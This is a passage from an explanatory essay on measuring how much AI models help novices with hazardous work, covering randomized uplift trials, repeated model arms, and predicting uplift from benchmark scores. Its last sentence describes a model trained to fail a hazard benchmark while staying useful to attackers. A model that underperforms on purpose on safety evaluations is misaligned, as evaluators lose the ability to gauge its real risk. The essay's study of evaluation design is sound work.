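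The main obstacle is effort, since the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. Righetti also limits his proposal to releases that developers can reverse. A company that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a trial six months after its release comes too late.

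Researchers can also test several generations of models in the same trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design should also make recruitment easier, since everyone gets AI. A developer quoted in METR's update on its programming study (2026) compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

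A comparison of two models can't show how much either adds to the internet alone, so a hazard trial would still need a control arm without AI. If researchers also repeat one model from the previous trial, they can separate changes in people from changes in models. Here are two invented trials with similar recruits:

| Trial | Internet alone | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 15% | not available |
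| 2026 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

The older model's effect rises from 5 points to 8, which suggests people have become better at using it. The newer model adds another 10. Without the repeated arm, researchers would see only a rise from 5 points to 18 and couldn't tell how much of that came from the newer model. The design needs more participants, and the developer must keep the older model available.

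Benchmarks are much faster to run than trials, and METR proposes comparing models' benchmark scores with the uplift those models produced in trials, then using the scores to predict uplift for new models between trials. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark that might suit this purpose, with 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. It tests the agents alone, so only a trial could show whether novices get more done with higher-scoring models.

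Two or three trials would not be enough to establish the relationship between benchmark scores and uplift. If a model that scored 40% gave no uplift and one that scored 60% gave 10 points, a straight line would predict 20 points at 80%, but the true figure could easily be 12 or 40. The relationship may also change once people rely on it. Pearl and Bareinboim describe this problem in medicine, where doctors may use an easily measured sign, such as cholesterol, to predict whether a drug prevents disease. Once the sign becomes an official target, companies look for direct ways to change it, and it may no longer predict the disease as it did. Developers could likewise train a model to refuse or fail the benchmark's questions while leaving it just as useful to an attacker who asks different ones.
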